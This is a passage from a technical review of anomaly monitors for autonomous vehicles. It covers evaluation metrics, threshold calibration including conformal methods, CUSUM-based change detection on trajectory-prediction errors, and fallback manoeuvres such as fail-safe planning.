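AUROC also gives equal weight to every FPR from 0 to 100%. If a vehicle can tolerate an FPR of at most 0.1%, performance within that limit can change the AUROC by at most 0.1 percentage points. Two monitors could therefore have almost identical AUROCs even if one catches every anomaly within that limit and the other catches none.

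Precision–recall figures are more informative when anomalies are rare. Precision is the share of alarms that are real, and recall is the share of anomalies that the alarm catches, or 1 − FNR. The area under the precision–recall curve (AUPR) summarises precision over all levels of recall. Random guessing gives an AUPR about equal to the frequency of anomalies, instead of 50%.

On the MAAD dataset of simulated highway driving, the density method of Wiederer and colleagues had an AUROC of 86.3% but an AUPR of only 55.2%. When they treated normal driving as the class to detect, its AUPR rose to 97.2%, so interpreting a reported AUPR requires knowing which class it refers to.

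Precision also depends on the share of anomalies in the test, which is usually far higher than a vehicle would meet on the road. An assessor can use the test's FPR and FNR to recompute precision for the anomaly frequency expected in actual use, but this assumes that the normal cases in the test resemble normal driving.

### Setting a threshold from normal driving

An engineer can control the false positive rate without any examples of anomalies. The engineer first runs the monitor on logs of normal driving that the model did not see in training, since a model tends to give unrealistically good scores to its training data. The engineer then sets the threshold at a high quantile of the scores. If 99.9% of scores lie below it, the alarm fires in 0.1% of the logged decisions.

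The logs will probably contain a few anomalies, which matter when the target FPR is very low. With one anomaly per 100,000 decisions, 1,000 hours of driving at one decision per second contain 36 of them. If the engineer leaves them in and allows only one alarm in those 1,000 hours, the threshold will be above nearly all the high-scoring anomalies. Someone therefore has to review the highest-scoring cases and remove the real anomalies. However, removing every case that looks odd would make the FPR seem lower than it is, because harmless oddities cause the false alarms.

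The next step is to check the FPR separately for each type of road and weather. Suppose it rains during 10% of the driving, and the FPR is 0.8% in rain and 0.02% in dry weather. The overall FPR is then about 0.1%, as intended, but the vehicle has 29 false alarms an hour in rain and fewer than one in dry weather.

A higher threshold for rain would correct the alarm rate, but scores that trigger an alarm in dry weather would no longer trigger one in rain. This is reasonable if rain only makes traffic less predictable. If the scores are high because the model has learned too little about rain, the better response is to collect more data or restrict where the vehicle may drive.

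### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration adds a guarantee to the quantile method. Given n scores from normal cases and a tolerable FPR of α, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

The guarantee requires the new case to be exchangeable with the n old ones, meaning every order of the n + 1 scores is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to n + 1. With 999 old scores and α = 1%, k is 990. A normal case triggers the alarm only if its score ranks among the top 10 of 1,000, which happens with probability 1%. The guarantee holds for any score, even one from a poor motion model, although a poor score will miss more anomalies.

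Driving data often violate exchangeability. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) applies the method to a two-armed robot and sets the threshold using only normal runs. It warns that successive measurements are correlated and that worn hardware, drifting sensors or a changed environment can invalidate the guarantee. A motion monitor has the same problem when the fleet moves to a new city or the seasons change.

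Using one score per run avoids the correlation between scores within a run. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), which monitors robots controlled by learned models, takes the largest deviation from each calibration run. This bounds the probability that a successful new run will contain any false alarms. For a car, a run could be one trip. If trips last half an hour, a limit of one false alarm per 1,000 hours allows a false alarm in about one trip in 2,000, and the method then needs at least 1,999 calibration trips.

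Trips can still differ systematically by city, season or software version. Some proofs also cover dependent data. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) cites one showing that conformal methods still work for many non-exchangeable processes, but with a weaker guarantee. Before relying on such a result, an assessor would need to know how much weaker the guarantee is for the fleet's own data.

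### The extreme tail

The 1,999 trips amount to about 1,000 hours of driving, the same as the intended interval between false alarms. The logs must be at least this long to estimate the score that normal driving reaches only once in 1,000 hours.

If the logs are only that long, the threshold equals the highest score, which depends heavily on luck. Even if all cases are independent, there is a 5% chance that the true false-alarm rate is more than three times the target. To reduce the typical error in the estimated rate to about 10%, an engineer would need about 100 exceedances, or 100,000 hours of driving. At an average of 30 mph, that is 3 million miles, about half the mileage Xu and colleagues searched. A large operator may have such logs, but it would have to run every new version of the monitor on them.

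Recording more frames per second does not help much in setting the threshold. At ten frames per second, 1,000 hours of logs contain 36 million frames, but a swaying trailer that stays in view for 30 seconds can produce 300 exceedances. Counting these as 300 events instead of one greatly overstates how precisely the logs determine the threshold. It is safer to group exceedances into episodes and to keep all frames from one trip together in either the calibration data or the test data.

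An engineer can also fit a curve to the upper tail and extrapolate. This requires less data but assumes that the most extreme scores have the same causes as the moderately high ones. A rare tracking fault that shifts a car's tracked position sideways by several metres would violate that assumption.

### Thresholds that adjust themselves

Some monitors keep adjusting the threshold while in use, which avoids the need to recalibrate for every change. Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, analyses a simple rule of this kind:

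qₜ₊₁ = qₜ + η(eₜ − α)

Here qₜ is the threshold, eₜ is 1 if the alarm fires and 0 otherwise, and η sets how fast the threshold adjusts. Each alarm raises the threshold and each quiet step lowers it slightly. As long as the threshold stays within bounds, the long-run alarm rate equals α, whatever happens on the road.

This also holds during a fault. Suppose α is 1%, η is 0.05 and a fault permanently raises the NLL by 2. Atarmla proves that the fault will cause about 2/0.05, or 40, extra alarms in total. After that, the threshold is 2 higher and the alarm rate returns to 1%, although the fault is still there.

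A slow change is even harder to notice. If the NLL rises by 0.0001 per step, the alarm rate goes from 1% to 1.2% and stays there no matter how much the NLL rises. At one decision per second, the NLL rises by 10 in 28 hours. An alarm rate that stays on target is therefore not evidence that the monitor still detects faults.

More sophisticated rules cannot remove the problem entirely. Suppose a monitor must keep its FPR at α while harmless drift changes the scores by up to v per step in either direction. If drift lowers the scores by v per step while a fault raises them by 2v, the net rise of v is indistinguishable from harmless drift, so the monitor cannot detect the fault more often than it raises false alarms. For emergency control, it seems safer to fix the threshold and recalibrate it deliberately, or at least to limit how far it can move before someone investigates.

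### What normal driving cannot show

Researchers need anomalies to measure the FNR, because no amount of normal driving data shows how anomalies score. They often have too few anomalies to measure it.

If the true FNR is m, the probability that a monitor catches all of n independent anomalies is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for m gives the 95% upper bound:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

A monitor must catch 300 out of 300 anomalies to support a claim that its FNR is below 1%. If it misses one, the upper bound on its FNR rises to about 1.6%.

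If a monitor caught all 33 abnormal scenes in MAAD, we could conclude only that its FNR is below about 9%. If the three recordings of each type of anomaly count as one independent case, the bound rises to about 24%. For the cost test, which missed about 7 of the 90 harmful cases in nuPlan, the bound is about 14%, or higher if several cases came from the same scenario.

Conformal calibration can also control the false negative rate (FNR) if some anomalies are available. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) does this for a system that warns drivers when another road user is about to come too close. The system compares the predicted safety score of a new situation with those of known unsafe situations. It gives no warning only if the new situation scores as safer than nearly all of them.

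With 30 unsafe examples, this method can guarantee an FNR of 5%, but only as an average over all the sets of 30 that an engineer might have collected. If the engineer sets the threshold just low enough to catch all 30 known anomalies, the average chance of missing the next one is 1 in 31, or 3.2%. The 3/n rule instead bounds the FNR for the set actually collected. It gives a higher figure because a monitor with an FNR of 5% has a 21% chance of catching all 30 by luck. For that set, there is still a 5% chance that the true FNR is above 9.5%. An assessor who has to approve one particular vehicle should ask for this stricter kind of bound.

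Luo and colleagues also acknowledge that misses may be correlated. They argue that this matters little to an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one collision, but may matter to a company with a large fleet. If the monitor in one vehicle fails at a strange junction, the monitors in the others will probably fail there too.

In Luo and colleagues' tests on recorded driving, the FNR stayed within the guarantee, and the FPR was below 1% in many setups. Most of the experiments used about 50 unsafe examples, which they could find in ordinary logs because they defined danger by distance. Strange events are harder to collect, and with too few examples, a low guaranteed FNR leads to frequent false alarms. Luo and colleagues prove that, for warnings based only on the ranking of scores, T unsafe examples and a guaranteed FNR of ε imply an FPR of at least 1 − (1 + T)ε. With 30 examples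 and a target of 0.1%, the alarm would have to fire in about 97% of safe situations.

The guarantee also assumes that future anomalies are exchangeable with the known ones. This is reasonable for cars that come too close, but a new kind of event violates the assumption by definition.

### Staged, simulated and mined anomalies

Because real anomalies are scarce, researchers stage them, simulate them or search for them in logs. Each method over-represents some kinds of anomaly, so a false negative rate (FNR) measured on the resulting sample may differ from the rate on the road.

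Staging anomalies puts people at risk, so it suits only mild events or tests with dummies and soft targets. Wiederer and colleagues used a simulator for MAAD because of this risk. Someone told to skid or tailgate in a simulator may do so more obviously than a tired driver would, which makes the anomaly easier to detect. The designers also have to think of each type of anomaly in advance.

Bogdoll also generates anomalies in simulation, because many are too dangerous or impractical to record. He warns that detectors trained with example anomalies become biased towards those examples. Tuning a threshold on simulated anomalies can have a similar effect. For example, if every simulated wrong-way driver appears at 80 metres, the threshold may work only near that distance. Testing the monitor on types of anomaly left out of both training and tuning gives a better idea of how it handles new ones.

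Mined anomalies are real, but the search determines which ones end up in the test. In *nuReasoning*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language model to rate the difficulty of driving clips from 1 to 10. Human experts checked the clips rated 5 or higher and confirmed 81.72% of them as rare and challenging, which is the search's precision. Its recall is unknown because the experts did not check lower-rated clips.

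Huang and colleagues also required the unusual event to change how the recorded vehicle drove, for example by making it brake or change lanes. This excludes harmless anomalies, but it also excludes cases in which the vehicle should have reacted and did not, which are the most important ones for an emergency monitor to catch. The Waymo search could also easily overlook an object that the perception software failed to detect, because it relied partly on automatic detection, tracking and prediction.

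The bias is worst when engineers search the logs using the score they want to test. If they collect only events with a high NLL, an NLL alarm with a lower threshold will catch all of them, and its measured FNR will be zero even if it misses other anomalies on the road. An independent source, such as collision reports or complaints from passengers and other drivers, avoids this circularity, but it yields fewer cases and mostly events with visible consequences.

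## Combining evidence over successive predictions

A monitor scores the scene several times a second, and most anomalies last longer than one frame. A monitor that adds up evidence across frames can therefore detect much weaker anomalies than one that applies a threshold to each score separately, at the same false-alarm rate.

Suppose the scores, after rescaling, follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in normal driving, and the same curve with mean 1.41 during an anomaly. A score of 2 is then about six times as likely in an anomaly as in normal driving. If one decision in 67,000 falls in an anomaly, roughly the rate estimated from Waymo's logs, that score raises the odds of an anomaly only to about 1 in 11,000. Ten successive scores of 2 would multiply the odds by about 87 million, provided the scores are independent.

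### The cumulative-sum test

The cumulative-sum (CUSUM) test, which E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up this evidence frame by frame. Write f₀ for the distribution of scores before a change, f₁ for their distribution after it, and sₜ for the score at time t. Starting from W₀ = 0, the monitor computes

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + log( f₁(sₜ) / f₀(sₜ) ))

and raises an alarm when Wₜ reaches a threshold b. In the example, the logarithm equals 1.41s − 1, so a score of 2 adds 1.8 nats and a score of 0 subtracts 1. On average, the sum drops by 1 nat per frame in normal driving and rises by 1 nat per frame in an anomaly. The average rise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between f₁ and f₀.

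Taking the maximum with zero keeps the sum from becoming negative during normal driving. Without it, an hour of normal driving at ten frames a second would take the sum to about −36,000, and an anomaly would have to last another hour to bring it back to zero.

*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) surveys the theory. For independent scores, a threshold of b = |ln α| keeps the false-alarm rate at or below α per decision. The average detection delay is roughly b divided by the average rise per frame. Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that, when false alarms are very rare, no test has a much shorter worst-case delay.

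A system that makes ten decisions a second makes 36 million in 1,000 hours. Because anomalies are rare, the target is one false alarm in that time, which requires a threshold of b = ln 36,000,000, or about 17.4.

| One false alarm per | Threshold b | Delay at 1 nat per frame | Delay at 0.2 nats per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10.5 | 1.0 s | 5.2 s |
| 1,000 hours | 17.4 | 1.7 s | 8.7 s |
| 1,000,000 hours | 24.3 | 2.4 s | 12.2 s |

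Making false alarms 1,000 times rarer therefore adds only 0.7 seconds to the detection delay if the evidence is strong. A threshold on single scores would have to be about 5.4 to trigger only once in 36 million normal frames. During the anomaly in the example, a score exceeds that threshold only once in about 34,000 frames, so the average wait is nearly an hour, compared with 1.7 seconds with combined evidence.

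### Choosing f₁ without knowing the anomaly

Engineers can estimate f₀ from logs of normal driving, but they rarely know f₁. According to *Quickest Change Detection with Mismatched Post-Change Models* (2016), a wrong f₁ lengthens the detection delay. If f₁ is wrong enough, the sum tends to fall during the anomaly, as it does in normal driving, and the test may never fire.

One workaround is to assume that an anomaly raises the whole distribution of scores by a fixed amount κ. If the scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and the true shift is η, each frame adds κ(η − κ/2) nats of evidence on average. For a true shift of 2.5, the average is 2 nats when κ = 1, zero when κ = 5 and −25 when κ = 10. Underestimating the shift is therefore safer than overestimating it.

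### Why correlated errors break the guarantee

The formulas above count every frame as new evidence, but a car that drifts off its predicted path tends to stay off it for many frames.

In an extreme case, the score in the example changes only every ten frames. A block of ten frames then adds 14.1s − 10, which exceeds 17.4 whenever s is above 1.94. This happens in 2.6% of normal blocks, so the alarm fires about every 38 seconds instead of every 1,000 hours.

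As a remedy, Xie and colleagues describe computing both densities conditional on all earlier scores. A repeated score then adds no evidence, because both models already predicted it. This restores the guarantee under some further conditions, but detection must still wait for enough independent evidence. With one independent score a second, limiting false alarms to one every 1,000 hours requires a threshold of b = 15.1. If each independent score contributes 1 nat, detection takes 15 seconds.

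### Change detection on prediction errors

Tongfei Guo, Lili Su and colleagues have developed this approach for motion models over three studies. All three use the same recorded traffic, from ApolloScape (dense city streets), NGSIM (highways) and nuScenes (mixed city driving), and the same two forecasters, GRIP++ and FQA. The researchers monitored prediction error, usually the average distance between a car's predicted and actual positions over the forecast. They created anomalies by slightly altering cars' recorded paths to mislead the forecaster.

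Guo, Banerjee and colleagues (2024), in *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, apply the plain CUSUM test. They fit f₀ and f₁ to the errors before and after the alteration. The alteration raised the average error by 35% to 165%, depending on the dataset and forecaster. On ApolloScape, with all tests set to the same false-alarm rate, the CUSUM test detected the change in 3 samples when it used the full shape of both distributions and in 8 when it used only their means and variances. Of two older methods, a moving z-score took 15 samples and a chi-square test took 50.

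The delay of 3 samples is less impressive than it looks because it requires a threshold low enough to allow frequent false alarms. Guo and colleagues report an average rise of 1.98 nats per step for this case, so the total rise over three steps is about 6 nats. A threshold of b = 6 guarantees only about 400 steps between false alarms, or 40 seconds at ten steps a second. With b = 17.4, the delay would be about 9 steps. In an example they plot with b = 7, the alarm came 14 steps after the change.

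The paper also gives inconsistent figures for how much evidence each step provides. For FQA on ApolloScape, one table gives 0.20 nats per step and another gives 1.01. At b = 17.4, the first figure implies a delay of 86 steps and the second a delay of 17.

The guarantee is the standard one, which assumes independent errors with known distributions. The errors on NGSIM cannot be independent, because each forecast covers 25 frames and shares 24 of them with the next. A forecast's average error is also unknown until all 25 frames have passed, so a vehicle might have to wait up to 25 frames longer than the reported delay.

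When f₁ is unknown, Guo and colleagues use the shift method. They prove that, when false alarms are very rare, no other test has a much shorter worst-case delay across all true shifts of at least κ. A test designed for one particular shift can still detect that shift faster. If the true shift is 2.5 and errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the test with κ = 1 gains an average of 2 nats per frame, while κ = 2.5 would gain about 3.1. In an experiment with a true shift of 2.5, the test with κ = 1 detected the change, but tests with κ = 5 and κ = 10 did not.

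### Low-error and high-error modes

A single f₀ has to cover both an empty highway and a crowded junction. *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo and Su, 2025) finds that errors in normal driving fall into a low-error mode and a high-error mode. The high-error mode accounts for 5.9% to 42.3% of cases, depending on the dataset and forecaster. Mode changes are barely visible in the number of cars or their speeds, so the method infers the mode from the error itself.

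At each step, the test picks the mode that best explains the current error and compares f₁ with that mode's distribution. It keeps a separate sum and threshold for each mode. The first large errors of a real anomaly may look like errors from the high-error mode, which would make them weaker evidence of an anomaly.

In simulated error sequences, the gain over a CUSUM test with a single f₀ depended on how the modes switched. The last two columns convert the reported logarithms to steps.

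| How the modes switch | Delay, single f₀ | Delay, two modes | Steps between false alarms, single f₀ | Steps between false alarms, two modes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 12.3 | 11.8 | 2,800 | 3,000 |
| At random each step | 13.8 | 12.9 | 1,800 | 2,600 |
| Depending on the current mode | 18.7 | 11.2 | 1,200 | 2,200 |
| In an arbitrary pattern | 17.2 | 12.0 | 1,300 | 2,500 |

The test with two modes was better in every row, but at ten steps a second even its best result means a false alarm every five minutes. In another experiment, Guo and Su varied how much information about the anomaly the test was given. The delay rose from 8.2 steps with full information to 12.4 with none, while the false-alarm rate stayed near 0.035. By the paper's definition of that rate, this is one false alarm every 29 steps.

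With full knowledge of the anomaly, the new test had an AUROC of 93% for GRIP++ and 95% for FQA, compared with 87% and 89% for the single f₀. The NLL baseline, which scores frames one at a time, had AUROCs of 48% and 53%. The areas under the precision–recall curve were much lower, at 0.11 and 0.20 for the new test and 0.05 and 0.08 for the single f₀.

The paper leaves the formal guarantee for switching modes to its successor. An engineer also cannot calculate the false-alarm rate from the thresholds, because the formula divides a limit in nats by the expected nats per step, giving a number of steps, but the algorithm compares that number with a sum in nats. The engineer therefore has to measure the rate during normal driving.

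### A hidden Markov model of the errors

The third study, *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, 2026), models the switching between modes with a hidden Markov model. The mode is unobserved and changes at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current mode, and each mode has its own distribution of errors. The estimated probability of a switch at each step ranged from 0.15 for cars following each other on a highway to 0.91 in areas full of pedestrians.

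The test needs no f₁. It collects the errors in blocks of m = 50 and forms pairs of consecutive errors, which reflect how the modes switch as well as how large the errors are. It then measures how far the pairs in a block differ from those in normal driving, using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

D² = E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Y, Y′)] − 2E[k(X, Y)]

Here X and X′ are pairs from the block, Y and Y′ are pairs from normal driving, and k is a measure of similarity that is highest for identical pairs. If both sets come from the same distribution, pairs are as similar between the sets as within them, and D is close to zero. The monitor adds up D over successive blocks, as in CUSUM, after subtracting an offset ζ:

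W = max(0, previous W + D − ζ)

The new test, DC-MMD, had an AUROC of 93% on NGSIM, 89% on nuScenes and 84% on ApolloScape. On the same datasets, the 2025 test reached 88%, 82% and 77%, and single-frame NLL reached 71%, 64% and 58%. When DC-MMD caught 95% of the anomalies, it still had a false-positive rate of 24% to 39%.

Its delay was 17.5 steps, compared with 26.9 for the 2025 test, 41.4 for a classical CUSUM test and 59.4 for single-frame NLL. With heavier-tailed errors, which produce more extreme values, its delay rose by 17% to 18%, a smaller increase than for any of the other methods. But when the anomaly was unknown, the simpler shift method did just as well, with a delay of 16.4 steps against 16.7. Guo and Su point out that this result depends on choosing the right κ.

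The false-alarm results are hard to interpret because the paper compares most delays at a mean time to false alarm of "about 2" without giving a unit. If the 2 is a base-ten logarithm, as in the 2025 table, the mean time is 100 steps, or ten seconds at ten steps a second.

The guarantee adapts a theorem from *Data-Driven Quickest Change Detection in (Hidden) Markov Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2022). As in the classical test, the time to a false alarm grows at least exponentially with the threshold, while the delay grows at most in proportion to it. The theorem allows correlated errors, but it requires that the influence of the current state fade quickly and that the anomaly change the distribution of pairs.

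The published settings do not clearly meet the theorem's other conditions. Guo and Su set ζ to 0.05, the average D in normal driving, so W does not tend to fall between anomalies. The time to a false alarm then grows roughly with the square of the threshold rather than exponentially. Zhang and colleagues' proof also requires the offset ζ to exceed twice an error term that is at least 0.20 for blocks of 50. Even if the fixed reference distribution halves this requirement, 0.05 is too small.

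The worst-case delay also cannot be 17 steps if the test checks W only at the end of each 50-step block. The figure may come from the sliding window mentioned in a note on computing requirements, but the theorem covers separate blocks.

A more basic difficulty is that the theorem models normal driving as a single, stable hidden Markov model. If the probability of a switch rises from 0.15 to 0.91 when a car leaves the highway for a busy shopping street, the distribution of pairs also changes. The test could flag this ordinary trip as an anomaly unless it has a reference for each type of road.

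### Using NLL as the input

All three tests monitor prediction error, a distance that does not account for how certain the forecast was. A 2-metre error counts the same whether the model predicted a spread of 0.3 metres or 3 metres. The CUSUM test works with any score, however, so an engineer can apply it to the NLL of each car's position at a fixed time after the forecast.

The calculation is simple if the forecast is a single bell curve in two coordinates. Let s be the amount by which the NLL exceeds its value at the centre of the forecast, which is the residual information described earlier. If the forecast is correct, s follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. If the actual deviations are twice as large as the model expects, the mean rises to 4, and the logarithm in the CUSUM formula becomes

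log( f₁(s) / f₀(s) ) = 0.75s − 1.39

On average, the sum then falls by 0.64 nats per frame in normal driving and rises by 1.61 nats per frame in the anomaly. If frames are independent and b = 17.4, detection takes about 11 frames.

The shift method works poorly with this score. With κ = 1, a frame adds 1 nat if s is at least 1 and otherwise resets the sum to zero, so an alarm needs 18 frames in a row with s at least 1. If deviations doubled, the alarm would take about 400 frames on average. An engineer who switches from prediction error to NLL therefore also has to choose a new f₁.

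Real forecasts have several candidate trajectories and imperfect spreads, so f₀ should be estimated from logged scores rather than from the exponential formula. Plan likelihood can also serve as the input, but successive plans overlap heavily, which makes correlation a serious problem.

None of the three studies accumulates the forecaster's own NLL. Even the NLL baseline in the 2026 study uses only the sequence of errors, so its poor results are weak evidence of how an accumulated forecast NLL would perform.

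### Persistent shifts and sudden events

Accumulating evidence works well for detecting lasting changes. When a fleet starts work in a new city, each frame may provide only 0.02 nats of evidence, but the sum still reaches 17.4 nats after about a minute and a half. This delay matters little if the vehicle is driving normally and the aim is to make it more cautious.

A sudden event may end before the sum reaches the threshold. Suppose a car cuts in, and its movement adds 1 nat per frame for one second. The sum rises to about 10, and once the car has settled in its new lane, ordinary scores bring it back to zero within another second or so, so the alarm never fires. Even if the evidence had continued, the sum would have taken 1.7 seconds to reach the threshold, which could be most of the time available for braking.

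The three studies mainly test changes that persist once they have begun, so their delays are weak evidence of how quickly a monitor would detect a cut-in. They also follow only one target car per scene. A monitor can pool the scores of all cars into one sum to detect that the vehicle is in a new city, but it needs a separate sum for each car to detect a dangerous driver. With twenty cars in view, the threshold for each sum has to rise by ln 20, or 3.0 nats, to keep the total false-alarm rate the same. If a sum grows by 1 nat per frame, the higher threshold delays detection by three frames, or 0.3 seconds.

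### Running a fast test alongside a slow one

A threshold on single scores detects a sudden event at once if the event is extreme enough. In the bell-curve example, a score of 6 exceeds the single-score threshold of 5.4, but it adds only 7.5 nats to the CUSUM statistic, which would need three such frames to raise an alarm. Xie and colleagues note that, for a given false-alarm rate, the single-score test maximises the chance of detecting a change at the moment it occurs. CUSUM instead minimises the worst-case delay, so there is a good case for running both tests and raising an alarm when either one fires.

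If each test runs and resets independently, the combined false-alarm rate is at most the sum of the two rates. Two tests that each produce one false alarm per 1,000 hours therefore produce at most two per 1,000 hours together. The total will be lower if the same tracking glitch often triggers both.

To keep the total at one false alarm per 1,000 hours, an engineer can allow each test one per 2,000 hours. This raises b by ln 2, from 17.4 to 18.1, and delays the slow test by 0.07 seconds at 1 nat per frame or 0.35 seconds at 0.2 nats. The fast threshold rises from about 5.43 to 5.55. In theory, then, the loss of sensitivity is small. But real scores usually have heavier tails than a normal distribution, and the fast threshold depends entirely on the tail, so it may have to be much higher.

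The allowed false alarms need not be split evenly between the slow and fast tests. If the slow test only makes the vehicle more cautious, it can have a larger share, which leaves a stricter limit for the fast test that triggers hard braking. Guo and colleagues suggest a tiered alarm with several thresholds as future work.

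## Choosing a fallback manoeuvre and keeping it available

An alarm is useful only if the vehicle can switch to something safer than its current plan. Since the alarm means that the motion model's forecasts may be wrong, the fallback manoeuvre must not depend on them, as a lane change would if it relied on the model's prediction that the next lane will stay clear. One suitable fallback is to stop short of any place the car ahead could reach.

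An emergency system designed for a different fault can easily break the rule. *General Fail-Safe Emergency Stopping for Highly Automated Vehicles* (Beyerer, Doll and colleagues) describes a hydraulic brake that stops a car after a complete electrical failure. While the electronics still work, a planning unit keeps choosing the brake pressure that would be safest if they failed in the next quarter of a second. The unit gets its collision risks from the regular planner. This makes sense for a power failure, because the forecasts made just before the failure were probably sound. After a likelihood alarm, however, the unit would be choosing the brake pressure from forecasts that the alarm had put in doubt.

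Even a fallback manoeuvre that doesn't use the forecast relies on the current positions of other road users. If the perception system has missed a car, the vehicle may hit it during the fallback, just as it might under the normal plan.

### What each fallback needs

| Fallback | What it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down and leave larger gaps | Some time before any conflict | A conflict already under way |
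| Stop in lane | Brakes, grip and a clear road ahead | A car close behind, a motorway lane, a junction or level crossing |
| Pull over | A free shoulder and a safe path to it | No shoulder, or traffic in the lanes between |
| Steer around the hazard | Free space to the side, and grip | Another road user who moves into the same space |
| Ask a human | Several seconds, and a connection if the human is remote | Sudden events, lost connections |

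Slowing down is the mildest response and the easiest to reverse, so it suits an alarm that is often false. Slowing from 15 m/s to 10 m/s cuts the braking distance at 5 m/s² from 22.5 metres to 10 metres.

How hard a vehicle should brake when stopping in its lane depends on the traffic behind it. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 60 km/h, followed at the same speed by a car whose driver brakes at 9 m/s² after a 1.5-second reaction time. If the ego vehicle brakes at 9 m/s², the following driver needs a gap of 25 metres to avoid a collision. If it brakes at 3 m/s², about 5 metres is enough, but the ego vehicle then takes 46 metres to stop instead of 15. Beyerer and colleagues consider full braking typically safest at low speed on dry city streets, and risky on wet roads or on highways with a car close behind. They also give reasons to delay braking, such as clearing a level crossing or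 an intersection first.

According to *Automated vehicles* (2026), the hard shoulder is usually the least risky place to stop, especially on a motorway, where stopping in a traffic lane is not normally considered safe. But a vehicle in the far lane of a three-lane motorway has to cross two lanes to reach the shoulder. Without relying on the forecast, it has to allow for anything the cars in those lanes might do, and in dense traffic that may leave no way across.

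Evasive steering has the same difficulty, with less time to resolve it. Its advantage over braking is greatest at high speed. At 30 m/s, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 56 metres to stop, while moving 2 metres sideways with a lateral acceleration of 4 m/s² takes 1.4 seconds, during which the car travels 42 metres. At 15 m/s, the car needs only 14 metres to stop but 21 metres to move sideways. Steering is therefore worth considering mainly when the vehicle is moving too fast to stop in time and has measured, rather than predicted, that the space beside it is free.

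A human can understand a strange scene that the software cannot interpret, but needs time to do so. Beyerer and colleagues note that from SAE Level 3 upwards, where the car no longer needs constant supervision, engineers cannot count on the driver to react in time. A remote operator also has to receive the video and work out what is happening. A human can therefore help resolve the situation after the vehicle has slowed or stopped, but the vehicle needs another fallback for the seconds before that.

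### The minimal risk condition

Stopping and pulling over are both minimal risk manoeuvres. They are meant to bring a vehicle that cannot continue its trip safely to a minimal risk condition, which is a stable and usually stopped state. *Automated vehicles* groups the reasons for starting such a manoeuvre into faults, reaching the border of the operational design domain, and unexpected reasons. A likelihood alarm would usually belong in the last group.

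A minimal-risk manoeuvre is not necessarily low-risk. *Automated vehicles* assumes that the system picks the manoeuvre with the lowest overall risk, but not that the vehicle ends up in an acceptable position. If the best available option was to stop in a motorway lane, there is a strong incentive to rejoin traffic or try to reach the shoulder, although moving again can add risk.

*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) sets a stricter standard for the manoeuvre. A vehicle that brakes without analysing its surroundings is not performing a minimal risk manoeuvre, even if it happens to stop somewhere safe. By this standard, braking triggered directly by a likelihood alarm would not qualify.

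A stop can also harm people who were never at risk of a collision. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026) analyses publicly documented incidents and reports that automated vehicles in fallback have obstructed traffic, interfered with emergency responders and made access harder for passengers and pedestrians. It identifies remote guidance and teleoperation as possible solutions. An assessor should ask where the vehicle will stop, who will need to get past it, and how it will leave.

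### Fail-safe planning

If a vehicle starts looking for a safe way to stop only after the alarm, there may no longer be one. Fail-safe planning avoids this by having the planner hold a checked emergency manoeuvre at all times. Magdici and Althoff (2016), in *Fail-Safe Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a version with the following steps:

1. The planner predicts the most likely movement of the car ahead, such as keeping its lane or changing lane, and plans a comfortable trajectory for the next five seconds.
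2. It computes an occupancy set, which encloses every place that the car ahead could reach, however unlikely.
3. It looks for an emergency manoeuvre that branches off from the comfortable trajectory, slows the ego vehicle to a standstill and stays outside the occupancy set.
4. Half a second later, it repeats these steps with new measurements. If it finds a new trajectory with a safe emergency manoeuvre attached, the vehicle continues. Otherwise the vehicle carries out the emergency manoeuvre it already has, until it stops or the planner finds a new safe trajectory.

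The condition in step 3 is

E(t) ∩ O(t) = ∅ for every t until the ego vehicle stands still

where E(t) is the space that the ego vehicle occupies at time t and O(t) is all the space that the other car could occupy.

Only step 1 uses the forecast. A wrong forecast may make the ride jerky, but the emergency manoeuvre remains valid because it does not depend on the forecast. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) presents the safety argument as an induction. The vehicle starts in a safe state with a verified fail-safe trajectory, and it accepts a new plan only if it will also have a verified fail-safe trajectory at the next step. If the search fails, the vehicle can still use the previous fail-safe trajectory.

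Magdici and Althoff tested their planner against cars recorded on a Los Angeles freeway. In one scenario, the ego vehicle drives at 20 m/s and starts 37 metres behind a car travelling at 13.5 m/s. After 4.5 seconds, the other car unexpectedly moves left, into the ego vehicle's path. The ego vehicle crashed when its planner used only the most likely forecast, but the fail-safe planner avoided the collision. The fail-safe planner also avoided a collision in a scenario with two other cars. These few scenarios cannot show how often the method would brake unnecessarily. The recorded cars also could not react to the ego vehicle.

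The published settings also fall short of the stated guarantee. A car travelling at 20 m/s needs two seconds to stop, even when braking at the paper's limit of 10 m/s², but the occupancy set covers where the other car might go for only one second. An assessor should compare the stopping time with the time covered by the occupancy set for any planner of this kind.

### Assumptions and the cost in caution

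The guarantee holds only while other cars stay within the assumed limits. Magdici and Althoff assume that other cars do not reverse or leave the road, that their acceleration stays below a maximum, and that they stop accelerating at a set top speed. If a driver violates one of these assumptions, the planner drops the simplified model based on it and uses a larger set of positions the car could occupy. This improves later plans, but the emergency manoeuvre already planned relied on the violated assumption.

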